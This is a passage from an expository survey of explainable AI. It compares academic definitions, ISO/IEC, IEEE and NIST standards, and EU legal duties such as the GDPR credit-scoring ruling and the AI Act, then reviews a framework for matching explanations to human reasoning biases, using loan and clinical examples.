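Small changes in wording can greatly change what these definitions require. *In Terms of Explainability* compares four of them. One, by Köhl and others, says that an explanation makes any representative of a target group understand. Taken literally, this means that the letter explains nothing if even one applicant fails to understand it. A later version by Chazette asks only that the information contribute to understanding, which almost any true and relevant remark does. *In Terms of Explainability* also uses "contribute",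 but its definition includes a goal, so one can ask whether the information contributed enough for that purpose.

It also separates the system that gives an explanation from the system being explained. In its example, a smart coffee machine fails to make a coffee because it is cleaning itself, and a phone app later tells the frustrated owner why. The owner gets the explanation at a different time and place from the event. The same is true of a letter that arrives two weeks after a lender's decision, when the applicant may have forgotten what they wrote on the form.

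### What produces understanding

Chazette and colleagues treat understanding as something to measure and don't say what brings it about. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, attempt this, drawing on research into how people explain things in everyday life. They define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and break it down as

explainability = reasoning (transparency | background knowledge)

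The vertical bar means "given". Understanding results when either the explainee or the explainer reasons about transparent information from the model in light of what the explainee already knows.

Sokol and Flach illustrate this with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions. A reader can follow a small tree if they know how such diagrams work and what the features mean. A very large tree is just as transparent, but most readers can't reason about it, so an algorithm has to do that for them. The algorithm can find the end point the applicant reached and look for a neighbouring one with a different outcome. If the lender's formula were a tree, the branch for applicants with one missed payment and an income in the top band would split by time in the job, with refusal for less than one year and approval for one year or more. The applicant could learn, without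 seeing the tree, that one year in the job would have been enough.

On this account, simulatability, Lipton's test of working through the whole calculation, may also not be enough to show understanding. Sokol and Flach point to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Carrying out every step of a model similarly shows only that someone can follow instructions. Sokol and Flach would test understanding with questions, as teachers do, and they expect people who understand to cope with new cases. For example, an applicant who understands the formula could work out that they would need four years in the job after a second missed payment, while one who has merely memorised "one year in the job" could not.

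Readable models can also mislead people who lack the right background. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and others in which people without technical training assumed that the first question in a decision tree concerned the most important feature.

Palacio and colleagues distinguish explanation from interpretation. They define an explanation as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand things related to those facts. For a neural network, the facts might be its parameters, or how sensitive its output is to each part of an image. Interpretation then assigns a meaning to the description. For example, people using a heat map must agree on which colours stand for high values.

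This separates describing a model incorrectly from misinterpreting a correct description, two errors that are easy to confuse. In the earlier blood-pressure example, "−20 for age" correctly describes the model's calculation, but "age protects against the disease" misinterprets it. A developer who checked only the description would miss this problem, while someone who asked the doctor what the number meant would find it immediately.

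The two accounts disagree on whether the audience has to be human. Palacio and colleagues say it does, and treat information used only by another machine as part of a verification system. Sokol and Flach allow the recipient to be an algorithm, although they mostly write about people.

### The Degree of Explainability

In *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) derive a numerical measure of explainability from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that to explain is to answer a question with the intention of producing understanding. Software can't easily detect an intention, so they look for signs of it in the text. If someone asks how you are, "Fine" answers the question but hardly explains anything, while "Fine, because I passed my exam" also answers why. They conclude that a text explains more when it answers more of the basic questions (why, how, what, who,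 when and so on) about the things that need explaining.

Their Degree of Explainability puts this idea into practice in five steps:

1. Someone lists the aspects to explain, such as the missed payment and the score.
2. The program combines each aspect with each basic question, which gives "Why the missed payment?", "How the missed payment?" and so on.
3. It splits the text into small statements of about one clause each.
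4. A language model turns every question and statement into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists measures how well the statement answers the question. The program ignores similarities below 0.15 and statements that nearly repeat a better one.
5. The program adds up the remaining values for each question about each aspect, averages the sums over the aspects, and then averages over the questions.

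Take a letter with two aspects and two questions, and some invented similarities:

| Aspect | Why? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The letter's overall score is 0.60, the average of 0.65 and 0.55. The values for separate statements add up, so a score can exceed 1.

Sovrano and Vitali tried the metric on IBM's demonstration credit approval system. The system's text scored 0.46 when it gave only the decision, and 1.52 when it also listed the factors that mattered most for changing the decision. With a different language model, the scores were 0.23 and 0.86. They acknowledge that comparing an explanation with no explanation is an easy test. They therefore also compared the metric with quiz results from two user studies, which involved more than 190 people, and report statistically significant results.

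The detailed scores from the credit system suggest that the language model may be scoring text partly on whether it is on topic, and not only on whether it answers the question. The score for "why" rose from 0.46 to 1.53, as it should. But "who" also rose from 0.47 to 1.45 and "where" from 0.44 to 1.46, although a list of credit factors contains little information about either.

The metric also does not measure whether the text is true. "We refused the loan because your income is too low" could score as well as the correct reason even if it is false. Sovrano and Vitali accept this because they regard truth and explainability as separate qualities. They note that some very good scientific explanations turned out to be false.

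Because the program needs no test subjects, anyone can repeat the measurement and get the same result. But a text gets the same score whether the applicant or the auditor reads it, unless someone chooses different aspects for each. All questions carry equal weight, since Sovrano and Vitali think any other weighting would be subjective. Adding statements on the topic can raise the score but never lower it, even if the text becomes too long for the reader to finish. The metric is best seen as a measure of the material available for explaining, which a person still has to understand.

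### Turning definitions into specifications

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, propose five levels of explanation, inspired by the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Each level after the first adds a component:

- Level 0 has no explanation, so the lender's letter says only "refused".
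- Level 1 adds an explicit explanation, such as the contribution of each input.
- Level 2 adds alternative explanations, so the lender could offer a counterfactual instead.
- Level 3 adds knowledge of the explainee. The system might know that this applicant disputes the missed payment, and begin with that.
- Level 4 adds interaction, and the applicant can ask why a colleague got the loan.

Atakishiyev and colleagues use a 1983 BBC interview with the physicist Richard Feynman to show why the explainee's knowledge matters. The interviewer asked why magnets repel each other, and Feynman explained that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew and that each answer could prompt another question.

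The levels work as a checklist. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that a system with more components isn't necessarily better. A level 4 system, for example, could give fluent but false answers. A lower level can be enough for a known audience. If the bank writes its letters for people with no financial training and tests them on such people, the system doesn't need a profile of each applicant.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* leaves presentation aside and asks what information an application needs from the system. It uses three dimensions:

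- Source is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside it.
- Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers the use of the current inputs, while a model explanation also covers how training data and background knowledge produced the model.
- Scope is what the explanation is for. A justification concerns particular decisions, and teaching conveys how the system behaves more generally.

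The paper describes depth as especially neglected. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, an attribute explanation can show which parts of the image the system relied on. The people in charge would also want a model explanation, which might reveal where else the system will make the same mistake.

For everyday user experience, the paper accepts post-hoc rationalisation. It suggests that an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than the true one, as long as it matches the system's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it. For investigations and legal compliance, it requires introspective explanations at the depth of the model. The bank's auditor is in this second group of users and would want to know where the penalty of 3 points for a missed payment came from. The paper adds that such users may be the easiest to satisfy on presentation, because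 they have strong reasons to work through difficult material.

The refused applicant is harder to classify. As a customer who wants to know what happened, the applicant seems to fall under user experience, where a plausible account would be enough, but they need the real reason if they appeal. A specification should therefore choose the source of the explanation based on what the person will do with it, and a bank that can't tell in advance who will appeal should give everyone the real reason.

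### Whether anyone can verify understanding in advance

Engineers object that these definitions set a requirement nobody can check before release, which makes it of little practical use. A developer can count the rules in a model, but whether an explanation "enables the applicant to understand" depends on how a person the developer has never met will respond to it. Sokol and Flach concede that an explainee's background knowledge and mental model are vague and hard to capture.

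*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a literature review, defines self-explainability without reference to an audience, as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. A tester can therefore check for it by running the system and seeing whether an explanation appears, but this doesn't show whether the explanation helps anyone. Still, any definition is better than none, and only 56 of the 105 studies in the review defined explainability, either explicitly or implicitly.

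Definitions based on the audience's understanding refer to people the developer hasn't met, as usability requirements do. For example, the usability standard ISO 9241-210, as Sovrano and Vitali quote it, defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Companies test such requirements all the time, usually by recruiting some of these users before release. Chazette and colleagues argue that defining explainability by understanding makes it measurable, because questionnaires and usability tests already exist.

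The lender could require that, after five minutes with the refusal letter, at least 80% of applicants without financial training can pick out which of four changes would have led to approval. This requirement specifies the system, aspect, addressee, context, explainer and information, and sets a pass mark for the test. The lender can mark the answers against the formula, so a letter that falsely gave low income as the reason for refusal would score badly.

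A test of this kind is more reliable than asking people whether they understand, as some questionnaires do, because people often believe they understand something better than they do. Sokol and Flach mention this belief, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Trying to explain something to somebody else is a good way to find out whether one understands it.

Researchers have started to run such tests. *Requirements on Explanations* used a quality framework to add explanations to an existing navigation system and evaluated them in an experiment. *Exploring the means to measure explainability* developed a quality model for checking explainability requirements and tried it in a small study with practitioners and researchers. These studies suggest the approach is workable, but it is far from routine. In *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hashemi,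 Darejeh and Cruz (2023) cite a review of work on counterfactual explanations by Keane and others, in which fewer than 21% of the papers tested their systems on users. Chazette and colleagues found no consensus on how best to evaluate explanations.

Testing understanding the way usability is tested still leaves some uncertainty. If 50 randomly chosen applicants all pass the test, the lender can be 95% confident only that no more than about 6% of all applicants would fail. No sample can establish that every representative of the group will understand, as the definition by Köhl and others requires, so a testable requirement has to specify what share of the audience must understand. The result also applies only to the letter, formula and group tested, so the lender has to test again if it changes its formula or starts lending to students.

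## Definitions written into standards and law

Suppose a bank's contract requires its supplier to provide an "explainable" credit score. The supplier delivers a chart of how much each input matters on average across customers, but the bank wanted a reason it could print on each refusal letter. Some researchers support each reading, so neither side can show that the other has broken the contract. A published definition in the contract might have prevented the dispute. The supplier's engineers would have known what to build, and the bank and its regulator could have run the same test.

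For this purpose, the parties need to use the same definition, even if it isn't the best possible one, just as the makers of a nut and a bolt need to use the same thread. The definition must also be precise enough for two testers to reach the same verdict on the same system.

Standards bodies give similar reasons for their work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) argue in the introduction to their joint standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), that shared concepts let buyers compare the quality of products. IEEE, an engineering association, pointed out in *Standard for XAI* (2021), the request that started one standards project, that many products were claimed to be explainable but no standard existed for classifying them as partially or fully explainable.

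### Three ISO/IEC definitions

ISO and IEC have defined explainability at least three times. The earliest of these definitions, in the technical report *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020), is the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". The report defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. For the lender, explainability would concern this applicant's refusal, and interpretability how scoring formulas work in general. Both are matters of degree, but the definitions include no scale and don't specify whose understanding counts.

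Under the 2022 terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, a system is explainable if it can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" and people can understand what it expresses. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted this definition to promote alignment. ITI adds that an explanation should answer "why" without arguing that the decision was the best one. The lender's letter could meet this definition by listing the missed payment and the short time in the job, without defending the refusal. The definition doesn't specify which factors are important, and reasonable attribution methods can give different answers.

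The newest definition comes from ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). It defines a system as explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for what it does. This is close to the academic definitions that depend on the audience. The lender would have to choose an audience before anyone could judge whether its system is explainable.

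A system can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. Suppose the lender sends a letter that contains only the word "refused" but lets its auditor read the formula. The system expresses no factors, so it fails the 2022 definition. It can still meet the 2025 definition for the auditor, because a note to that definition includes methods that enable people to interpret the system for themselves. Suppose the lender instead lists three factors in technical language. The system may meet the 2022 definition if some humans can understand the list, but it fails the 2025 definition for any applicant who can't.

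The disagreement is odd because the same ISO/IEC subcommittee wrote both documents, and the 2025 specification lists the 2022 standard as a required reference. In the specification's introduction, ISO/IEC acknowledge a "terminological inconsistency" in the field. They use "explainability" as an umbrella term so that the guidance can help with legal requirements, whichever term appears in them.

A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification also defines what counts as a reason. A reason can be a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that relies heavily on postcodes. The lender's written policy might support refusing this applicant because of the missed payment and the short time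 in the job. Those two facts would then be a justification, and would count as an explanation under the draft, even if the network had ignored them.

Two other terms in the draft are closer to being measurable. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability, as in Lipton's account, is people's ability to work out the output in their heads. The explanation "We refuse everyone who has missed a payment and approve everyone else" is very easy to apply. Of the 72 possible combinations of inputs, it wrongly predicts approval for 2 and refusal for 11, so its behavioural accuracy is 59 out of 72, or 82%. The draft's definition of behavioural accuracy sets no minimum, so the bank and its supplier would have to agree on one.

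The draft also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and an opaque box is a system that isn't intelligible in itself. A supplier's secret formula is closed but not opaque, so publishing it would solve the problem. Publishing the parameters of a large neural network would open the box but leave it opaque.

### IEEE's guide and its unfinished standard

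IEEE has two separate efforts on explainable AI. The finished one is IEEE 2894-2024, the *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. IEEE's board approved it on 15 February 2024, and IEEE (2024) lists it as an active standard. The guide defines explainable AI, describes types of method and the situations each suits, and covers how to evaluate their performance. In IEEE's system, a guide suggests good approaches but doesn't impose requirements, so a supplier could follow this one and still have no certificate of explainability.

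The other project, P2976, aims to provide something more like a certificate. IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, as it is currently titled, would set mandatory and optional requirements for a system "to be recognized as explainable". It would also define partially explainable systems and "fully or strongly" explainable ones. The bank could then write one of these classes into its contract.

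This standard doesn't exist yet. IEEE approved the project in February 2021, expected about 20 people to work on it and planned to submit the result for approval in July 2024. In IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025), the committee that reviews projects recommended approving a revised version of the project and extending its deadline to 31 December 2027. IEEE approved the revised project on 4 November 2025 and still lists it as active. The original scope included an XML schema, a machine-readable format for the requirements, but the current scope doesn't mention one.

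### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues divide explainability into parts:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
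- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is deliberately weak because the next two deal with the quality of the explanation. Any reason in the lender's letter would satisfy the first principle, even a false one. Explanation accuracy is also separate from the accuracy of the decision, so a lender can accurately explain a bad decision.

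Knowledge limits is the least familiar of the four principles, since it concerns when a system shouldn't answer. In NIST's example, a bird-identification program given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. The lender's formula accepts 0 to 3 missed payments. If an applicant has missed 6, or the credit record is blank, the system should pass the case to a person instead of calculating a score.

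The principles of meaningfulness and explanation accuracy can conflict. "We refuse everyone who has missed a payment" is easy to understand and correctly predicts this applicant's refusal, but the applicant would conclude that waiting is pointless, when one more year in the job would bring approval. The formula is completely accurate, but some applicants would misread it. NIST recognises this tension and lets the amount of detail vary with the audience, so a lender could give applicants a simplified explanation and its auditor the full detail.

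For a model this small, careful wording avoids most of the conflict, because the lender can give the applicant's sufficient reason in one short, true sentence. For an image classifier, there may be no true explanation that short, in which case the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The principles include no rule for weighing accuracy against brevity. NIST treats them as a basis for discussion, so a supplier can't be certified against them. It also published a companion report on the psychology of explanation, NIST IR 8367.

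### The right to know the logic of a credit score

EU law requires companies to explain some decisions, but it doesn't define explainability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case very like the lender's. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

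According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

If the lender's neural network had relied on postcodes, a letter about the missed payment would not describe the principles it actually applied, even if the bank's policy supported the refusal. A justification that satisfies the ISO/IEC draft could therefore fail in court.

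Full disclosure isn't enough either, because the court held that merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Simple formulas can mislead people too, which weakens any argument the lender might make that its own formula is too simple to fall under this rule. The court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender could do this with the counterfactual about one more year in the job.

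Suppliers often object that their formula is a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that raises this objection must take it to an authority or court, which balances the interests involved.

The right applies only to solely automated decisions, but Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a broad interpretation of this condition in a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A credit agency therefore can't always avoid its obligations by pointing out that the bank made the decision.

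### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act might not cover a lender's scoring formula if staff chose the weights themselves, because its recitals exclude systems based on rules defined only by people. It is more likely to apply if a program learned the weights from past loans.

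Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, called the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps the deployer do this. Here the deployer is the bank, which would need to know, for example, that a score of 3 is just below the threshold and that the formula wasn't designed for applicants with six missed payments. Article 13 doesn't directly entitle the refused applicant to anything.

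Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it matters most when a human, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision and the GDPR right to an explanation may not apply.

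The applicant could therefore ask whether the officer always follows the score, which the formula alone wouldn't show. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must also enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The GDPR ruling supports this reading only by analogy, because it interprets a different law.

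The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 along with most other rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain product safety laws. A credit-scoring system already on the market by the December date will generally fall under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

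It is less clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can invoke the right before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have postponed the article if they had wanted to. The lender could also cite the exemption for systems already on the market, because its wording covers the whole Act, not only the postponed rules.

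### Agreement and testable requirements

All these instruments connect explainability with people's understanding, and none of the definitions or duties described here is met simply because a model is simple. Beyond that they disagree about who has to understand and what a tester could check:

| Instrument | Status | Who must understand | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 29119-11 | Technical report | Not specified | Someone's level of understanding, on a scale the tester has to supply |
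| ISO/IEC 22989 | Voluntary standard | "Humans" | Whether the system gives factors that people can follow |
| TS 6254 | Voluntary specification | A given audience | Whether that audience grasps the reasons |
| NIST IR 8312 | Voluntary principles | The intended audience | Whether an explanation appears, and whether the system declines unsuitable cases |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, from December 2027 for credit scoring | The deployer | Whether bank staff interpret scores correctly |
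| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, with its present effect open to dispute | The affected person | Whether the answer covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Law in force | The person whose data the system used | Whether the account matches the procedure and lets the person challenge the result |

Each of these checks can become a proper test only if the lender or a court adds a pass mark, such as the share of applicants who must understand the letter. P2976 is the only instrument here intended to set mandatory conditions for calling a system explainable, and it is still unknown whether it will contain measurable thresholds.

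The GDPR ruling is the most demanding of the instruments now in force, because it requires an explanation to describe the procedure accurately and in terms the person can understand. A court can also check some explanations easily. For example, an expert can test a statement about the effect of one more year in the job by running the formula again with that value changed.

No published study appears to show that any of these instruments has made the design of AI systems more uniform. Such a finding would be surprising, since TS 6254 dates from September 2025 and Article 13 doesn't yet apply. The terminology standard has had more time. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in June 2023, and it had to replace conflicting national standards by the end of that year. This made the official vocabulary more uniform across 34 countries but didn't restrict what suppliers could build.

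TS 6254 allows very different designs. Its list of approaches, which ISO/IEC describe as non-exhaustive, includes readable models, post-hoc methods and systems that generate a rationale as an extra output. Explanations may be numbers, pictures, text, examples or interactive tools. Two banks could follow the specification and give the same applicant explanations with almost nothing in common, if one used a three-line formula and the other used a neural network and a chatbot.

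## Matching explanations to the steps and errors of human reasoning

A bank can meet every standard and still not know which explanations to show its loan officers. Developers often choose whichever explanation method is popular. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) recommend choosing each explanation for the step of reasoning it supports or the error it could prevent.

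Their framework has four parts: how people should reason, how AI systems generate explanations, how people actually reason, and how explanations can support good reasoning or reduce errors. The parts are connected by what they call pathways, which lead from a human need to a type of explanation. They drew these pathways from philosophy, psychology and medical research, then tried the result with hospital doctors. Their handout for developers, *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, turns the framework into a procedure. The developer identifies what users are trying to work out and which biases are likely, follows the pathways to suitable explanations, and combines these in one interface.

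### How people should reason

People usually ask for an explanation when something differs from what they expected. According to the framework, they then want to narrow down the causes, form a general picture, and predict or control what happens next. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three forms of inference that they can use. The lender's refused applicant, who is in the top income band with one missed payment and no years in the job, could use all of them:

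- Deduction goes from premises to a conclusion that must follow. Given the formula and the three values, the applicant can work out the score of 3 and the refusal.
- Induction goes from cases to a generalisation. If the lender has refused ten people with three missed payments, the applicant may expect it to refuse the eleventh.
- Abduction goes from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. If the letter says only "refused", the applicant may suspect the missed payment, since a top-band income can hardly be the problem.

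Analogy is reasoning from one case to another, as when a lawyer cites a precedent. Wang and colleagues treat it as a weak form of induction because it relies on a single example.

The philosopher Karl Popper's hypothetico-deductive model combines these forms into a method of inquiry in which a person notices a problem, forms a hypothesis, deduces what else would have to be true, and looks for evidence against the hypothesis. For example, the applicant might think that one missed payment is always enough for refusal. If that were true, nobody with a missed payment would get a loan. But a colleague with the same salary and one missed payment got a loan after two years in the job, so the hypothesis is false. The applicant can then form a better one, that a missed payment is decisive only when combined with a short time in the job.

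The framework also includes expected utility, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. If a repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 1,000, a loan with a 10% risk of default is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. At a 5% risk, it is worth +45. A loan officer with a borderline case therefore needs to know how the risk would change with the inputs, which a list of the most important inputs doesn't show.

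### What explanations can supply

The second part sorts AI techniques by the reasoning they support. Rules let users make deductions, and similar cases help them draw analogies. Probabilities help with induction and weighing outcomes. The framework also breaks explanations into elements, such as an input's value, its attribution or an example case. This helps designers notice when two displays contain the same information. For instance, a bar chart and a sorted list of the same attributions support the same reasoning.

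In a companion paper, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, match the goals of explanation to questions that users ask. The lender could answer them as follows:

| Goal | Users' questions | What the lender could show |
|---|---|---|
| Find and filter causes | What were the inputs? Why? Why not? | The missed payment and the short time in the job together led to refusal |
| Generalise and learn | How certain is this? When does it happen? | Someone with the same income and payment record, but one year in the job, got the loan |
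| Predict and control | How to? What if? | One year in the job would be enough, and a form lets the applicant try other values |

Lim and colleagues know of no explanation based on feature attribution that serves the last goal, despite the popularity of attributions. An attribution such as "−3 for the missed payment" gives the direction and size of an effect but doesn't show whether a clean record would change the decision. With the lender's formula, an applicant who also knows the score and the threshold can work this out by adding 3 to the score. In a model whose inputs interact, this method can give the wrong answer.

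### Fast thinking and its errors

The framework bases its account of how people actually reason on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised. The theory distinguishes System 1 thinking, which is fast, intuitive and uses mental shortcuts called heuristics, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, analytical and effortful. An experienced doctor may use System 1 to recognise a condition at a glance, but its heuristics can also produce systematic errors, or biases.

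Wang and colleagues took four biases and their remedies from Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet (2015), in *Understanding Decision Making in Critical Care*, an overview for intensive-care doctors. The remedies were mental habits for doctors to practise. The framework's contribution is to have the software do part of the work:

| Bias | Error | Habit for doctors | Explanation to display |
|---|---|---|---|
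| Representativeness | Judging by resemblance to one condition without checking others | Compare the patient with typical cases | Prototype patients for each diagnosis |
| Availability | Overestimating how common memorable events are | Look up the base rate | How often each diagnosis occurs |
| Anchoring | Fixing on an initial value or idea | Imagine that the diagnosis was wrong | Attributions for several outcomes, counterfactuals |
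| Confirmation | Looking only for supporting evidence | Try to disprove the diagnosis | Findings before the predicted diagnosis, base rates |

Careful reasoning can also fail if the user relies on a tool that is less accurate than they think. The framework's remedy is to show the system's inputs and certainty, so that users can judge how much to trust it.

### Prototypes, base rates and alternatives

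A doctor who sees a fever and low blood pressure may diagnose one infection because the patient resembles a typical case of it, even though the patient more closely resembles a typical case of another disease. To counter this error, the framework recommends showing a prototype for each diagnosis, ranking the prototypes by similarity and highlighting the differences.

Past cases influence doctors' diagnoses. Norman and Brooks report that similarity to an earlier example accounted for about 30% of diagnosis in studies of dermatology. In *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, Eva (2004) describes experiments in which doctors were more accurate on skin conditions that looked like ones they had seen before. In another experiment, sharing an irrelevant detail with an earlier patient, such as being a banker, affected a later patient's diagnosis. A prototype display could therefore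 help or mislead, depending on which features the program uses to measure similarity.

The remedy for availability bias is to show the base rate, meaning how common an outcome is overall. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its importance with a calculation about breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but 99 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, come from women with cancer.

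Showing doctors the base rate of a disease can correct their beliefs about how common it is. It may not help with base rate neglect, in which people know the rate but give it too little weight. The displayed rate could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues would take it from the training data or from the starting value that SHAP uses for its attributions. That starting value is the model's average output over a set of background cases, so it matches the true frequency only if the model is right on average and the cases are representative.

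von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when the training data are skewed. They asked 46 people online to tell the common cold, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from two AI models, one of them trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants gave an answer before and after seeing each piece of advice. The skewed model made it harder for them to judge when to rely on the AI, and its bias and their base rate neglect reinforced each other. A designer who took "base rates" from such skewed data would present the model's bias as a fact about the world.

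The framework recommends countering anchoring by showing how the same findings relate to several diagnoses. If low blood pressure raises the predicted risk of both shock and a heart attack, a doctor who thought of shock first may consider the other. The framework also adapts psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", in which people assume that their decision has turned out badly and work out why. A counterfactual might be that the model would no longer predict shock if the patient's oxygen level had been normal. Sensitivity analysis tests whether small changes to the inputs change the prediction.

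A stable prediction can still be wrong. An image model that recognises fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them may give the same answer no matter how the fish changes. Stability checks can show a doctor that the model's output is fragile, but they can't confirm the diagnosis.

### Findings before the diagnosis

To counter confirmation bias, Wang and colleagues propose showing doctors the findings before the prediction. Designers usually follow the opposite advice, showing the result and its certainty first and letting users open further details, so as not to overload them. But a doctor whose screen opens with "shock: 85%" may look for low blood pressure, find it and stop. This is backward reasoning, from a hypothesis to evidence for it. Wang and colleagues cite research that associates it with novices and diagnostic errors, while experts tend to reason forward from the findings.

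There is good evidence that a suggested diagnosis changes what doctors notice. In a radiology study that Norman and Brooks describe, attaching a suggestive patient history to X-ray films increased the number of features readers saw by about 50%, even on normal films. Eva reports that a suggested diagnosis makes clinicians less likely to identify features of alternatives, and that they give less weight to those they do identify. Asking them to list the evidence removed this bias if they did so close to the time of diagnosis. According to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Green and Chen found that people working with AI performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation.

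The evidence that forward reasoning is better in itself is much weaker. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999), in *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning*, taught psychology students to diagnose heart problems from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The forward group gathered all the data before using rules to reach a diagnosis. The backward group tried to work out the diagnosis first and then looked for supporting features. The backward group was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the forward group. The forward group could no longer see the ECG after listing its features, so a second experiment let them keep it, but the backward group still did better, by 61.9% to 49.4%.

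Eva also disputes the contrast between experts and novices. Both form hypotheses very quickly and reason in both directions, but experts are more likely to think of the right hypothesis. If so, novices make more errors because they know less, and changing the order in which they reason won't necessarily help.

These results are compatible if the harm comes from receiving somebody else's diagnosis, because the students in the backward group came up with their own. If so, the interface should hide the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has one, but it doesn't need to make the doctor study every reading before forming a hypothesis.

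The framework's version of the remedy also has a practical flaw. Its "findings" are input attributions, which always measure how much each input contributed to a particular output. A chart of how much each vital sign contributed to "shock" therefore reveals the prediction. To keep the prediction hidden, the first screen would have to show only the readings, or attributions for many diagnoses without their overall risks.

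### A trial with 14 clinicians

To try out the framework, Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic aid for intensive care. They trained a boosted-tree model on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. This type of model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model estimated a patient's risk of various conditions from the first 24 hours of vital signs. Its 833 inputs were 7 statistics for each of 17 vital signs in each of 7 time windows.

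No doctor could read 833 attributions, so most of the explanations had one value per vital sign. But if that value is the sum of 49 attributions, positive and negative ones can cancel out and make an important vital sign seem irrelevant.

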